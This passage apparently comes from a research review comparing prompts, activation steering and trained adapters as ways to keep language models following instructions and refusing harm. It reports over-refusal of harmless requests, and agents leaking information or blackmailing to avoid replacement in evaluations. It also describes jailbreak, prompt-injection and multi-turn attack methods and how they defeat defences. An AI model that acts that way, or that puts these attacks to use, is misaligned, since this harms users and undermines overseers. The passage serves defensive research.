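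Results were less regular for agents, which use tools to carry out tasks. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) added up to 200,000 tokens of padding to harmful and harmless tasks. When the padding was random tokens, GPT-4.1 nano's refusal rate on harmful tasks rose from about 5% to about 40%. Grok 4 Fast's rate fell from about 80%, but the paper is inconsistent about the size of the fall, which is to about 10% in the abstract and by half in the results section. GPT-5 kept refusing at a high rate.

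A rising refusal rate doesn't necessarily show that a safeguard is working, because a model that can no longer do the task will also do less harm. GPT-4.1 nano's score on *harmless* tasks halved over the same range, and Grok 4 Fast's dropped to zero. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of the refusals.

More recent agents show a similar tension. On *BLINDSPOT* (2026), a benchmark of long tasks that use tools, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 4% of unsafe tasks but refused 17% of harmless ones. Some agents refused at first but complied later. This was rare in the strongest models and much more common in weaker ones, which suggests that refusing once and continuing to refuse are partly separate abilities.

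The steepest decline comes from conversations in which somebody keeps pushing. Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, had a second copy of each model play a user who persistently pursued a harmful goal. They tested three open-weight models with two starting requests. Counting the messages of both sides, the share of safe replies changed as follows:

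| Point in the conversation | Safe replies, range across models and requests |
|---|---|
| First reply | 85–100% |
| Message 11 | 38–61% |
| Message 101 | 15–44% |

These conversations combine length with pressure, and there was no control in which the user talked about something harmless for a hundred messages, so they don't isolate the effect of dilution. The simulated user's messages tended to become safer later in the conversations, but the assistant's replies kept getting worse. Salmani and Lewis think the assistant's earlier concessions may have caused this, which would fit Robinette and colleagues' finding that models continue the pattern of their previous replies.

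The exact percentages are uncertain because all the safety labels came from one guardrail, Llama Guard 4. In the *LongGuard* experiments, the same guardrail detected only 55.5% of harmful texts even at the shortest length. If it missed as many here, the real share of safe replies would be lower than reported, though false alarms would have the opposite effect.

### When the attacker can respond

Deliberate dilution is harder to defend against than accidental dilution, such as in a long coding session, because an attacker can adapt to the defence. If the defence boosts attention to the instructions by a fixed amount, the attacker can add enough text to offset it. Setting a target share of attention for the instructions, as SpotLight does, largely prevents this.

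The attacker can then stop relying on filler and add competing instructions. A target of 10% leaves about 90% of the attention for everything else, and some of that may go to the attacker's text. The defender can raise the target, but in earlier experiments the model then started to neglect the user's question. The attacker doesn't face this trade-off, because a useless answer to the user does the attacker no harm.

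Instructions also compete for influence in a trained model, but the model can respond to what a competing instruction means, for example by disregarding a request because it came from a tool. Raising the weight of the operator's text increases that text's influence regardless of the competing text's content.

No published test seems to use attention steering to maintain an operator's instruction against an attacker who dilutes it, adds rival instructions, and revises both tactics in response to the defence. The attack collections in *LongGuard* don't fill this gap, because nobody revised those prompts to defeat chunking or sharpening.

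*Attention Slipping* (Hu, Chen and Ho, 2025) is the closest test of attention steering. It found that successful attacks on a model's refusals tend to reduce the model's attention to the harmful request. The paper's defence sharpens attention across the user's prompt without changing the total attention the prompt receives. It was tested with an automated attack that optimised its text against the defended model. Across four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the attack's average success rate was 42% without sharpening, 34% with moderate sharpening and 23% with strong sharpening.

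Sharpening deserves to be taken seriously because it still worked when the attacker optimised against it, but its benefit was uneven. Strong sharpening cut the attack success rate from 63% to 11% on Qwen2.5 7B, but only from 11% to 9% on Llama 3.1 8B, which already resisted most attacks. It also reduced the quality of ordinary answers. Hu and colleagues used short prompts and one kind of attack, so the result doesn't establish that sharpening would withstand thousands of words of filler. Sharpening helped trigger trained refusals for requests that should be refused, but it didn't strengthen any written instruction.

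Evidence on attackers who add instructions comes from *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides commands in a web page or email to take over an agent. *CounterSteer* (Russinovich, 2026) tests a defence that edits activations rather than attention, and compares it with reminders and with training. Russinovich notes that no one has reported testing V-Steer or the other methods closest to his on agents against an attacker who knows the defence.

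A reminder reduced the success rate of fixed attacks on gpt-oss-20b from 48% to 27%. Reminders and other prompt-based defences lost most of their effect once the attacker could rewrite each injection after seeing how the defended agent responded. The activation edit remained more effective. After six rounds of rewriting, attacks succeeded 17.5% of the time against the edit, compared with 67% without a defence. SecAlign, a model fine-tuned to resist injection, did about as well as the edit overall.

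The activation edit and the fine-tuned model, SecAlign, differed on attacks that change a detail of an otherwise legitimate action by the agent, such as who receives a payment. Russinovich let the attacker try up to 24 wordings on each of 18 tasks. The attacker succeeded at least once on all 18 tasks without a defence, on 13 with the activation edit, and on one with SecAlign. SecAlign had an advantage because its training had included the same families of wording.

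## Experiments that edit activations

Russinovich's defence against prompt injection is a form of activation steering. Activation steering usually adds the same vector at every token. Unlike extra attention, the vector doesn't depend on an instruction in the context. It is as large at turn fifty as at turn one, even if compaction has removed every instruction.

If *h* is a token's activation vector at some layer, *v* a direction and α the strength, the new vector is

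$$h'=h+\alpha v$$

The addition doesn't pass through a softmax, so it takes no weight away from other text. But if α is too large, the addition can push *h* outside the range that the later layers learned to handle.

### How to find a direction

The simplest recipe compares averages. Researchers collect *n* answers that show a behaviour and *m* answers that don't, record the activations at one layer, and subtract one average from the other:

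$$v=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}h_i^{+}-\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}h_j^{-}$$

Suppose activations had only two numbers. Two French answers have activations (4, 1) and (6, 3), and two English ones have (1, 1) and (1, 3). The averages are (5, 2) and (1, 2), and their difference, *v*, is (4, 0). Adding half of *v* to a token with activations (1, 3) gives (3, 3), which is halfway towards French and otherwise unchanged.

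Suppose the second number measures how much a text is about food, and the French examples are mostly recipes, with an average of (5, 4). Then *v* is (4, 2), and steering towards French also steers towards food.

Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) created this problem on purpose in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*. They used ten concepts from AxBench, a benchmark that tests whether a method can make a model include a given concept, such as islands or dog training, in its answers. When they drew about 90% of the examples from one topic, the score of an unfiltered direction fell by 46%. Their method, CCS, filters out the parts of the direction along which examples of other concepts also vary, and its score fell by only 12%.

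### The Assistant Axis

The same subtraction can locate a whole persona. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three open-weight models with 27 to 70 billion parameters play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost. The models answered 240 questions in each role, under five different system prompts. The researchers averaged each model's activations for each role, then subtracted the average across roles from the average for the model's ordinary answers. A model's position along the resulting direction, the *Assistant Axis*, measures how close it is to its trained default persona.

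They used it to follow conversations of up to 15 turns in which another language model played the user. There were 100 conversations in each of four domains. In coding and writing, the models stayed within the Assistant's normal range. In therapy-like conversations and philosophical conversations about AI, they moved far away from it, although the simulated users weren't trying to break any safeguards. This happened with all three models and with three different models playing the user.

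The content of the user's latest message explained between 53% and 77% of the variation in where the model's next answer fell on the axis, but little of the variation in how far that answer had moved from the previous one. Requests for a checklist kept the model close to its default, while pressing it about its inner experience or confiding in it moved it away. This fits the measurements of drift in which content mattered more than length.

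It also means that a model's activations can return to the Assistant's range by themselves. In one conversation, a jailbreak made Qwen 3 32B act as a broker of insider information. After the user had asked for several ordinary explanations, its activations were back in that range, and in half of the reruns it refused to help with a fake passport.

A model is more likely to give harmful answers the further it moves from its default Assistant persona, but which persona it adopts also matters. The angel and demon personas are about equally far from the Assistant, and the demon gives more harmful answers.

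### Capping keeps the model near its default

Lu and colleagues turned the axis into a safeguard, *activation capping*. With *v* now standing for the axis, scaled to length 1, and τ for a threshold, they replace each activation by

$$h\leftarrow h-v\cdot\min(\langle h,v\rangle-\tau,\,0)$$

The term ⟨*h*, *v*⟩ is the projection, which measures how far *h* extends along the axis. Despite its name, the cap sets a minimum of τ for this projection. If τ is 3 and the projection is 1, the formula adds 2*v* to raise the projection to 3. If the projection is already 5, nothing changes.

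The researchers set τ near the average for the model's ordinary answers, and applied the cap in 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of the 80 layers of Llama 3.3 70B. On 1,100 prompts that use a persona to elicit harmful content, the cap cut harmful answers by nearly 60%. Scores for instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence didn't get worse, and some rose slightly. They chose the settings by their results on these tests, so the benefit might be smaller on new prompts.

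Without capping, these prompts succeeded between 65% and 89% of the time, depending on the model, so a 60% cut would still leave a success rate of roughly 26% to 35%. The same harmful questions without a persona succeeded at most 4.5% of the time.

The case studies are closer to the long conversations that worried OpenAI. In one, a simulated user grew attached to Llama and began talking about leaving the world behind, and Llama endorsed the idea. When Lu and colleagues replayed the user's messages with capping, Llama identified the distress and suggested contact with other people.

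Capping depends on alignment training because both its threshold and its direction come from the trained model's own answers. When Lu and colleagues added the axis to pretrained models, the models more often completed "My job is to" as a therapist or consultant would. Pretraining had supplied a helpful human type, and the association with being an AI came later. So capping preserves a persona that training built, and would also preserve its faults.

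Capping also does not enforce an operator's instructions. It stabilises the model's default behaviour but adds no weight to instructions that depart from that default. For example, an assistant told to answer in French could slip into English while still behaving like a typical Assistant, and the cap would not correct it.

The axis is probably not the only direction that would work. *Many Are My Names* (2026) uses a similar direction only as a measuring scale and doesn't treat it as unique. Lu and colleagues didn't test reasoning models or frontier models, and they measured drift only with simulated users.

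### Vectors made from instructions

A steering vector can also come from a written instruction. In *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering*, Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2024) ran models on the same inputs with and without an instruction about format, length, or words to include or avoid, and used the difference in activations as the vector. Adding the vector made models follow the instruction even when the prompt omitted it, and improved compliance when the prompt included it.

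Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, reran this method on four models and compared it with simply writing the instruction in the prompt. These are the rates of compliance with instructions about format:

| Model | Neither | Vector only | Prompt only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 mini | 12% | 29% | 73% | 82% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 11% | 39% | 67% | 79% |
| Mistral 7B | 7% | 20% | 62% | 63% |
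| Gemma 2 9B | 11% | 31% | 86% | 89% |

The vector conveys part of the instruction, but stating the instruction in a sentence works much better. As the last column shows, the vector can also supplement the text, though on three of the four models the combination made answers somewhat less coherent.

Heyman and Vandeputte found one likely reason for the gap by measuring how much a prompt changes the activations at each token of the answer. It changes some tokens strongly and others hardly at all, whereas most steering methods push every token equally. They therefore trained a small function λ that reads each activation and sets the strength for that token:

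$$h'=h+\alpha\,\lambda(h)\,v$$

Applying this in every layer brought compliance to within four points of the prompt's, or above it, on three of the four models. This version has to learn from examples of successful prompting, so it is itself a kind of training.

Stolfo and colleagues also added vectors from instruction-trained models to pretrained models. This improved the pretrained models, in some cases more than their own vectors did. Part of what training teaches can evidently be transferred as a vector, but the model that supplies the vector must be trained first.

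### Results that depend on the task and the strength

Guardieiro and colleagues compared their attention boost with several of these methods on Llama 3 8B. The methods differ in how they compute or apply their directions, and the researchers tuned each of these methods on separate validation data. The scores are the share of answers that show the target behaviour, which for harmful requests is giving a harmful answer.

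| Method | Persona | Emotion | Factual questions | Less toxic completion | Harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written instruction only | 0.860 | 0.693 | 0.625 | 0.640 | 0.000 |
| Difference of averages | 0.015 | 0.527 | 0.575 | 0.210 | 0.006 |
| Linear | 0.580 | 0.270 | 0.590 | 0.480 | 0.662 |
| PCAct | 0.585 | 0.050 | 0.520 | 0.300 | 0.169 |
| Projection | 0.230 | 0.047 | 0.570 | 0.400 | 0.412 |
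| Random baseline | 0.255 | 0.033 | 0.535 | 0.310 | 0.825 |

No steering method beat the written instruction except at producing harmful answers, and none was reliable. The difference of averages did best on emotions and almost nothing for personas. (A fifth method, PCDiff, has exactly the same printed scores as the difference of averages. This may be an error, since Guardieiro and colleagues credit it in the text with good results on personas.)

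The random baseline produced more harmful answers than any of the methods designed for steering. Trained refusal in this model seems to fail even when the change to its activations is unrelated to refusal. Anyone who adds a vector for tone or style therefore needs to check that the model still refuses the requests it refused before.

The steering strength also caused problems. When the researchers steered the model towards sadness and asked it to define art, a strength of 0.4 produced a fluent, melancholy answer. At 0.6, the model kept repeating the words "sense", "loss" and "grief" without finishing a thought. Guardieiro and colleagues suspect that editing activations directly puts the model in states that didn't occur in training, while attention steering only reweights information already present.

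These were early methods tested on an older model, and newer methods do better. In tests by Xenos and colleagues, CCS beat a short prompt at expressing emotions and personality traits and at answering truthfully on all three models they tried. The prompt still did better on all three models for AxBench's more specific concepts.

### Steering errors can build up

An instruction tends to lose influence over a long conversation, whereas the effect of a steering vector can build up. In the layers above the edit, the cached keys and values of earlier tokens already reflect the steering. A new token that attends to them picks up some of that shift in addition to the vector added to it directly.

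A toy calculation shows how much the shift could grow over a conversation. Suppose the vector adds 1 unit to each token, and each token also picks up half of the average shift in the tokens before it. The first token shifts by 1, the second by 1.5, the third by 1.63, and later ones approach 2. If tokens pick up 80% instead, the shift approaches 5. A strength that looked safe in a one-line test could then be far too strong by the tenth turn.

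*KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025) describes this compounding and avoids it by editing the stored keys and values once, after the model has read the prompt. V-Steer's edit to the cache also avoids the compounding.

Xenos and colleagues ran 30 conversations of 20 turns per method on Qwen3-8B. They kept the cache throughout and tuned the steering methods only on the first turn. For the prompted model, they put one sentence in the system prompt instructing it to work the concept into its responses. The table compares the average of the first three turns with that of the last three.

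| Method | On the concept | Fluent | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | 91% to 71% | 100% to 100% | 91% to 71% |
| CCS | 95% to 98% | 98% to 83% | 93% to 80% |
| Linear-AcT | 66% to 59% | 83% to 76% | 52% to 37% |
| Difference of averages | 51% to 50% | 65% to 13% | 36% to 10% |

The prompted model drifted off the concept but kept writing well. The model steered by the difference of averages stayed on the concept about as often as before, but its prose collapsed into repetition. CCS also lost some fluency but still outperformed the prompt. However, the prompt appeared only once, and the earlier experiments with reminders suggest that repeating it would have closed some of the gap.

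The cache may not be the only cause. A model also tends to continue the pattern of its earlier replies, so one repetitive answer could lead to the next even if steering had not affected the cached vectors. The experiment did not separate these two causes. Doing so would require feeding the steered replies back to the model as plain text and recomputing the cache.

Twenty replies of at most 300 tokens each total at most 6,000 tokens, and none of the steering experiments here comes near the length of the dialogues in *Persistent Personas?*. In principle, a steering vector should keep its effect better than an instruction does as filler accumulates, because filler can't shrink the vector. But the quality of the prose might still decline over dialogues that long.

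### Steering against the system prompt

One way to limit the damage is to steer only the tokens that need it. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, using steering that directly conflicted with an instruction. Their system prompts told Llama 3.3 70B that it had made a specific mistake, such as missing a security flaw in a code review, and ordered it to deflect when the affected user asked about it. A second set of prompts made the model dismissive towards people in distress.

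The researchers trained a simple classifier on 50 scenarios to tell honest from dishonest activations. They tested three methods of editing activations. The first adds a fixed vector to every token's activation. The second and third change only tokens on the dishonest side of the classifier's dividing line. The second moves these tokens to a typical honest value, and the third reflects them across the line, so tokens close to it barely move. All three methods restored much of the honesty and compassion that the system prompt had suppressed.

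Over ten turns with distressed users, the fixed vector gradually made answers less coherent and produced the most repetition. Answers stayed coherent with the two selective methods. On Llama, however, moving token activations to a typical honest value lowered scores on general tests, because the activations of neutral text lay near or below the line and the method moved them too.

The honesty vector also worked on a model that further training had damaged. Fine-tuning Llama on risky financial advice lowered its score on a test of honesty under pressure from 56% to 46%. A vector taken from the undamaged model raised the score to between 75% and 79%, depending on the method. This is well above the original 56%, and is the best evidence here that a vector can supply something trained alignment lacks.

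But the vector pushes in the same direction whoever is asking. Herbster and colleagues also steered the impostors towards honesty in a version of the game *Among Us*, where impostors win by lying, and their opponents' win rate rose from 49% to as much as 95%. The result is impressive as a test of strength but less so as a test of judgement, because the game's rules permit lying. A developer may want honesty to override every instruction, but a vector for French would keep pushing towards French even after a user entitled to choose the language had asked for English.

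### Prompts and vectors with the side effects counted

*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, October 2026) compared 23 methods on two Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters. It used up to 500 concepts and measured the intended effect as well as side effects on fluency, knowledge, mathematics, bias, truthfulness and safety. Any activation method that expressed the concepts more strongly than a prompt also did more damage overall.

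The all-layer version of Heyman and Vandeputte's method was the strongest steering method. On the smaller model's English prompts, it raised the concept score by 1.31 on a scale of 0 to 2, while the prompt raised it by 0.96. But it also lowered the score for answering the user's actual request by 0.48, while the prompt lowered it by 0.11. The difference of averages did worse than the prompt on both scores, raising the first by 0.31 and lowering the second by 0.27.

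When Yang and colleagues wrote the requests in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish, most methods still produced the concept, but the answers strayed further from the request. The prompt kept all of its overall benefit in the new languages, while the difference of averages kept less than half. The comparison covers only small models from one family, so the ranking might change on larger ones, though a larger model would presumably follow the prompt better too.

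### What a direction can carry

A vector works well for a concept or a tone because making it stronger gives more of the same thing, but many instructions depend on specific details. Heyman and Vandeputte's test included "Include two sections" and a request for three, which a single vector for dividing an answer into sections can't distinguish. When they left out instructions that need such details, their trained methods beat the prompt on two or three of the four models, depending on the version. They also found that, for several kinds of instruction, no single direction came close to reproducing the prompt's effect inside the model.

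"Ask before deleting anything" would be harder still. Comparing activations with and without that sentence might give a direction that mixes caution, asking questions and talk of deletion. An agent steered this way could ask before archiving, which the rule allows without asking, and could ask again after the user has agreed to a deletion, because the vector doesn't change when the user answers. Varying the strength by token would help only if something had learned to recognise a deletion and a valid confirmation. None of these experiments tested such a rule. The closest evidence is Russinovich's, where the activation edit did much worse than fine-tuning against attacks that changed one detail of a legitimate action.

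Text is also much quicker to change than a vector. If Yue had wanted to exempt old newsletters from her rule, she could have added a few words. A new vector needs new contrasting examples. Yang and colleagues used 72 pairs for each concept, and Herbster and colleagues used 50 scenarios for each trait. Some methods need only a few examples, and a program could generate them, but it would do so by giving a model the new rule in writing and recording its responses.

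## Direct comparisons of prompting, steering and training

A model's responses to a written rule can be used as training data or to derive a steering vector. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell and others, 2021) made an early comparison between putting a prompt in the context and training on it. The researchers placed fourteen sample conversations before a pretrained model's input, all showing a polite, helpful and accurate assistant. The prompt made the model's output less toxic and raised its scores on alignment tests, and large models lost little ability. Scores for avoiding harm also rose, although none of the conversations showed the assistant resisting a harmful request. The researchers still called the effect modest relative to the overall goal and didn't expect prompting to produce fully aligned behaviour.

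They then trained the prompt's effect into the weights, a technique they named *context distillation*. If *C* is the prompt, *p*<sub>0</sub> the original model and *p*<sub>θ</sub> the model in training, the training minimises

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_0(X\mid C)\,\|\,p_\theta(X)\big)$$

which measures how far the new model's predictions *without* the prompt are from the original model's predictions *with* it. Suppose the original model gives "Bonjour" a probability of 0.9 after an instruction to speak French and 0.1 otherwise. After successful distillation, the new model gives it 0.9 with no instruction at all. On many of the tests, though not all, distillation worked about as well as the prompt. The distilled model has no prompt that later text could dilute, but an operator can't change its behaviour by editing a sentence.

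*In-Context Alignment* (2023) tested whether examples in the context could replace alignment training altogether. For each user request, software found the most similar of 9,716 sample requests and placed them, with their answers, before the user's request in the prompt to pretrained Llama 2. The examples could fill 3,000 tokens of Llama 2's 4,096-token context, which left little room for a long conversation. Llama 2 needed no alignment training, but the method still relied on another model's, because the sample answers came from GPT-3.5-turbo, which had already been through alignment training.

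In more recent measurements by Vergara-Browne and colleagues, prompts alone improved pretrained models only modestly, which suggests that this approach is limited. Most of the interesting comparisons since then start from models that already follow instructions.

### A character in the prompt, in a vector or in the weights

In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) gave eleven characters, including a sarcastic, a poetic, a loving and a malicious one, to Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B. About ten first-person statements define each character.

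Their training has two stages. In the first, which resembles context distillation, another model, GLM 4.5 Air, answers a set of prompts with the character's statements in its system prompt. The model in training answers the same prompts without those statements, and the training teaches it to prefer GLM 4.5 Air's answers to its own. In the second stage, the model writes 10,000 reflections on itself, such as an encyclopaedia-style biography, and holds 2,000 conversations with itself, then trains on the resulting text.

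To test how well each method kept models in character, the researchers gave them 500 prompts, each with one of eight added instructions to drop the act. One of these instructions told the model to ignore any role-play and answer in a way true to its "real identity". A classifier then predicted which of the eleven characters each answer came from. Models given the character in a system prompt often went back to sounding like a generic assistant. Activation steering worked much better on Llama and Gemma but poorly on Qwen. Training worked best on average.

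This test is less of a contest between prompting and training than it looks, because both models can be obeying the user. The prompted model obeys by dropping its sarcasm, while the model trained to be sarcastic can obey the same instruction by staying sarcastic, since that is now its default. The result therefore shows that training changed the default, which is what Maiya and colleagues set out to show. It doesn't show whether the trained model would refuse a plain request to be serious, and for most characters an operator wouldn't want it to refuse.

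Another test comes closer to drift. The original model answered a question in its usual manner, and the researchers then asked the trained model to "Tell me more." The scores are F1 scores for recognising the right character in the second answer:

| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| Both stages | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |

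A single out-of-character reply was enough to make some of the half-trained models drift from their character, much as earlier replies affected the models in Robinette and colleagues' conversations. The second stage of training made the character more resistant. But the researchers ran this test only on trained models, and one such reply has a much weaker influence than forty-nine.

Trained characters also wrote more coherently. A judge model preferred their answers to those of steered models in 78% to 94% of comparisons. It preferred them to those of prompted models in 89% of comparisons on Llama and 93% on Qwen, but only 57% on Gemma, which is within the noise of an even split. The trained models had learned to imitate answers from the judge, GLM 4.5 Air, which may have biased the result. Maiya and colleagues acknowledge that using models as judges risks circularity.

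They also conclude that training left general abilities intact in every character except the malicious one. That seems slightly generous, because training Qwen to be loving lowered its score on TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common falsehoods, from 54.7% to 47.4%, though its score on WinoGrande, a commonsense test, rose from 59.5% to 70.0%.

### How constitutional adapters work

That study did not include long contexts or persistent attackers. *Constitutional Adapters* (Lowet and Kurzeja, 2026) tested both, mainly on Qwen3.5-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model. It compared system prompts and a refusal vector with small trained components.

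Claude Opus 5 generated the training data. It extracted principles from sections of Claude's constitution, invented situations that put pressure on each principle, and wrote documents about them. Filtering left about 18,000 documents, totaling 45 million tokens. Most were stories about an AI that behaves well, and about 2,000 were conversations in which a user asks for advice on a dilemma. None contained a harmful request or a jailbreak. A control corpus of the same size came from a made-up handbook on careful work. It covered subjects like gardening and home repair and left out ethics.

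The researchers trained two kinds of component on each corpus while leaving the model itself frozen. One is a *low-rank adapter*, which adds the product of two thin matrices to a weight matrix *W*:

$$W'=W+\alpha BA$$

In Qwen3.5-4B, each adapted matrix has 2,560 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 10.5 million numbers. *B* has four columns and *A* has four rows, so together they have 26,624 numbers. Adapters in eight layers total about 213,000. The other component is Heyman and Vandeputte's variable-strength steering vector, trained here on the documents instead of on the behaviour of a prompted model.

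Lowet and Kurzeja then subtracted the control component from the constitutional one. For the adapters, with subscripts for the constitution (*C*) and the control (*K*), the result is

$$\Delta W=B_CA_C-B_KA_K$$

Subtracting the control component is meant to remove changes in style and format that both corpora cause, leaving what the constitution adds. But the control could simply have learned the opposite of refusal, in which case subtracting it would add refusal. Fine-tuning on harmless text can weaken a model's safety training, and the control components did make most attacks succeed more often. Lowet and Kurzeja tested this explanation by applying the control component in reverse alone. That also weakened the defences, which counts against the explanation.

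These components have features of both sides of the comparison. A provider applies them at inference and can change their strength α for one conversation, as with attention steering. But they are produced by training on 45 million tokens, and they don't refer to any instruction in the context. They count as training for the question of whether salience can replace it, because they are trained dispositions in a removable part. They do show that such a disposition can be very small. The researchers trained them on the pretrained version of the model and attached them to the finished assistant with no further training.

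### Attacks close to the prompt and far from it

Lowet and Kurzeja compared a one-paragraph system prompt telling the model to refuse harmful requests with a summary of Claude's constitution of about 7,700 tokens, also used as a system prompt. The refusal vector is the difference between the averages for harmful and harmless requests.

They publish each defence's gain over the undefended model. Subtracting these gains from the undefended model's rates, and averaging the trained components over three training runs, gives the share of attacks that succeeded on Qwen3.5-4B:

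| Defence | Four fixed jailbreaks | Up to 75 random variants | Up to 15 revised attempts | Two multi-turn attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35% | 76% | 44% | 97% |
| Safety prompt | 13% | 16% | 26% | 93% |
| Constitution prompt | 12% | 32% | 19% | 95% |
| Refusal vector | 11% | 24% | 4% | 90% |
| Constitution steering | 9% | 48% | 35% | 81% |
| Constitution steering minus control | 11% | 29% | 14% | 67% |
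| Constitution adapter | 3% | 26% | 19% | 83% |
| Constitution adapter minus control | 4% | 13% | 3% | 67% |

A one-paragraph prompt worked about as well as the trained steering against fixed jailbreaks in short inputs. Lowet and Kurzeja describe prompts as comparable to their trained components in general, but only about a third as many attacks succeeded against the adapters as against the prompts.

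The system prompts protected the model less as the filler between them and the attack grew, up to 65,536 tokens of *The Horse in History*, a book from 1908. With enough filler, the prompted model resisted attacks less often than the same model with the same filler and no system prompt. The refusal vector and the constitutional components, which act at every token, kept working.

Dilution explains why a prompt's benefit would shrink towards zero, but not why it would go below zero, because an instruction with no influence should leave the model as it would have been without one. The undefended model resisted 45% of these attacks with no filler, 53% with 8,192 tokens of filler and 36% with 65,536, so filler clearly has effects of its own. The safety prompt also ends with an instruction to help fully with legitimate requests, "without hedging", which may keep its influence for longer than the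 part about refusing. Lowet and Kurzeja didn't test that.

This result has other limitations. The padding test used only one family of jailbreak. Qwen3.5-4B has full attention in only eight of its 32 layers and linear attention in the rest, so early instructions may lose influence faster than in a model with full attention throughout. Lowet and Kurzeja also didn't try repeating the system prompt after the book, which would have added only a short paragraph and put the instruction next to the attack, where prompts had worked well.

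A reminder is less likely to improve the prompts' results in the last two columns. With revised attempts, another model rewrites the jailbreak after seeing the replies, but each attempt is a single new message, so the system prompt is always close by. The prompts still let through 19% to 26% of these attacks, compared with 3% for the best adapter, so distance from the system prompt can't be the main reason the prompts fail here. Training isn't reliably better here, because the refusal vector did about as well as the best adapter, and constitution steering without the subtraction did worse than both prompts.

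In the multi-turn attacks, an attacking model starts with an innocuous topic and works towards the harmful goal over ten or more turns. Prompts lowered the attacks' success rate by 2 to 4 percentage points, while the refusal vector lowered it by about 8 and the constitutional components by about 15. Subtracting the control from the components doubled their reduction to about 30 points. No method made the target model safe, since two-thirds of the attacks still succeeded against the best ones. Results also varied a lot between training runs. With the control subtracted, between 42% and 96% of attacks succeeded, depending on the run, the component and the attack.

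The prompt and the adapter also differ in content. The constitution prompt has 7,700 tokens, while the adapter was trained on thousands of worked-out cases that Claude Opus 5 wrote when given the full constitution or the relevant section. Some of the adapter's advantage may come from the content of those cases rather than from having it in the weights.

### Misbehaviour without a jailbreak

Lowet and Kurzeja also ran a simulated audit, Petri Bloom, in which one model plays users and tools for up to fifteen turns and another scores the tested model's behaviour from 1 (best) to 10 (worst). The average score over six behaviours was 6.3 without a defence. The safety prompt lowered it to 5.6 and the constitution prompt to 6.0, but neither change was significant. The refusal vector and the adapter minus control each lowered it to 3.9, and the steering minus control lowered it to 2.8.

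One of the six is encouraging a user's delusions, as ChatGPT did with Allan Brooks. The undefended model scored 8.6 on this. The safety prompt lowered the score to 7.0, and steering minus the control lowered it to 3.1. On self-preservation, though, the constitutional components made the model worse before the control was subtracted. The adapter raised the score from 2.0 to 3.2 and steering raised it to 4.0, even though supporting human oversight is a central theme of the constitution.

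In another test, the model handles a fictional company's email and can leak embarrassing information to reach its goal or avoid replacement. It leaked in 39% of runs without a defence, 41% with the safety prompt, which lists things to refuse, and 21% with the constitution prompt, which sets out principles. The refusal vector reduced leaks to 8%, and the components with the control subtracted reduced them to about 3%.

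Some of that last improvement may come from worse tool use rather than better alignment. The control steering, trained on the handbook about careful work, also cut leaks, to 15%, but it lowered the model's score on a test of tool use from 78% to 45%. The leak test counts only leaks that appear in tool calls, so a model that is bad at using tools will leak less on it. This objection applies mainly to the steering, because the control adapter didn't reduce leaks at all.

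### What the adapters cost

The same subtraction gives absolute figures for the side effects. The first column is based on XSTest, a set of harmless requests with alarming wording, and a partial refusal counts as half a refusal.

| Defence | Harmless requests refused | Coding tasks passed | Tool-use score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 46% | 78% |
| Safety prompt | 10% | 44% | 77% |
| Constitution prompt | 13% | 45% | 72% |
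| Refusal vector | 15% | 44% | 77% |
| Steering minus control | 26% | 38% | 65% |
| Adapter minus control | 24% | 25% | 64% |

Lowet and Kurzeja report that over-refusal, averaged across two sets of harmless requests, the second harder than the first, rose by 10 to 18 points for the refusal vector and for both components with the control subtracted. They call the overall side effects moderate. That may be fair for a chatbot, but the adapter eliminated nearly half of the model's passes on coding tasks, which is too large a loss for a coding agent. Knowledge and mathematics scores fell much less, with average losses of at most about 5 points.

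Of the adapters from the three training runs, the one that best resisted multi-turn attacks also refused about 40% of the harmless XSTest requests, so a general tendency to refuse could account for part of its protection. Lowet and Kurzeja tested this by varying the strength. At the same rate of compliance with harmless requests, the adapter minus control protected better against multi-turn attacks than the refusal vector did, which suggests that it does more than make the model refuse. A provider could also use the adjustable strength in practice by raising it only in conversations that a monitor has flagged.

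Models with up to 8 billion parameters from three other families showed the same general pattern, but the effects were smaller and less consistent. The study didn't test attackers who could optimise against the adapter, or compare the adapter with training the whole model on the constitution. Lowet and Kurzeja expect adapters to add less to models whose ordinary training already includes such material.

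### How far alignment training reaches

The method for making these documents comes from Kutasov and colleagues, whose experiments on Claude models show how much the choice of training text matters. They first collected about 10,000 scenarios built like their test, kept the answers in which the model had behaved well, and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on them. This reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the answers also contained good reasons for behaving well, misbehaviour fell to about 3%.

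Their much smaller set of advice conversations did even better, with a rate of about 1%. In the last step of making that set, Claude rewrote each answer with the relevant section of the constitution in its context. Without this step, the rate was 19%. Much of the benefit therefore came from these sections of the constitution, which the trained model never saw.

Training can also fail to generalise to situations that seem close to the training data. Safety training for Claude 4 consisted mostly of chat, and it didn't carry over well to agents with tools. Behaviour in the agent tests improved slightly faster when the training conversations included tool definitions, which the tasks didn't need, and more varied system prompts. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios resembling the blackmail test, and the model almost never blackmailed anyone in that test. But it misbehaved much more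 often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from those scenarios.

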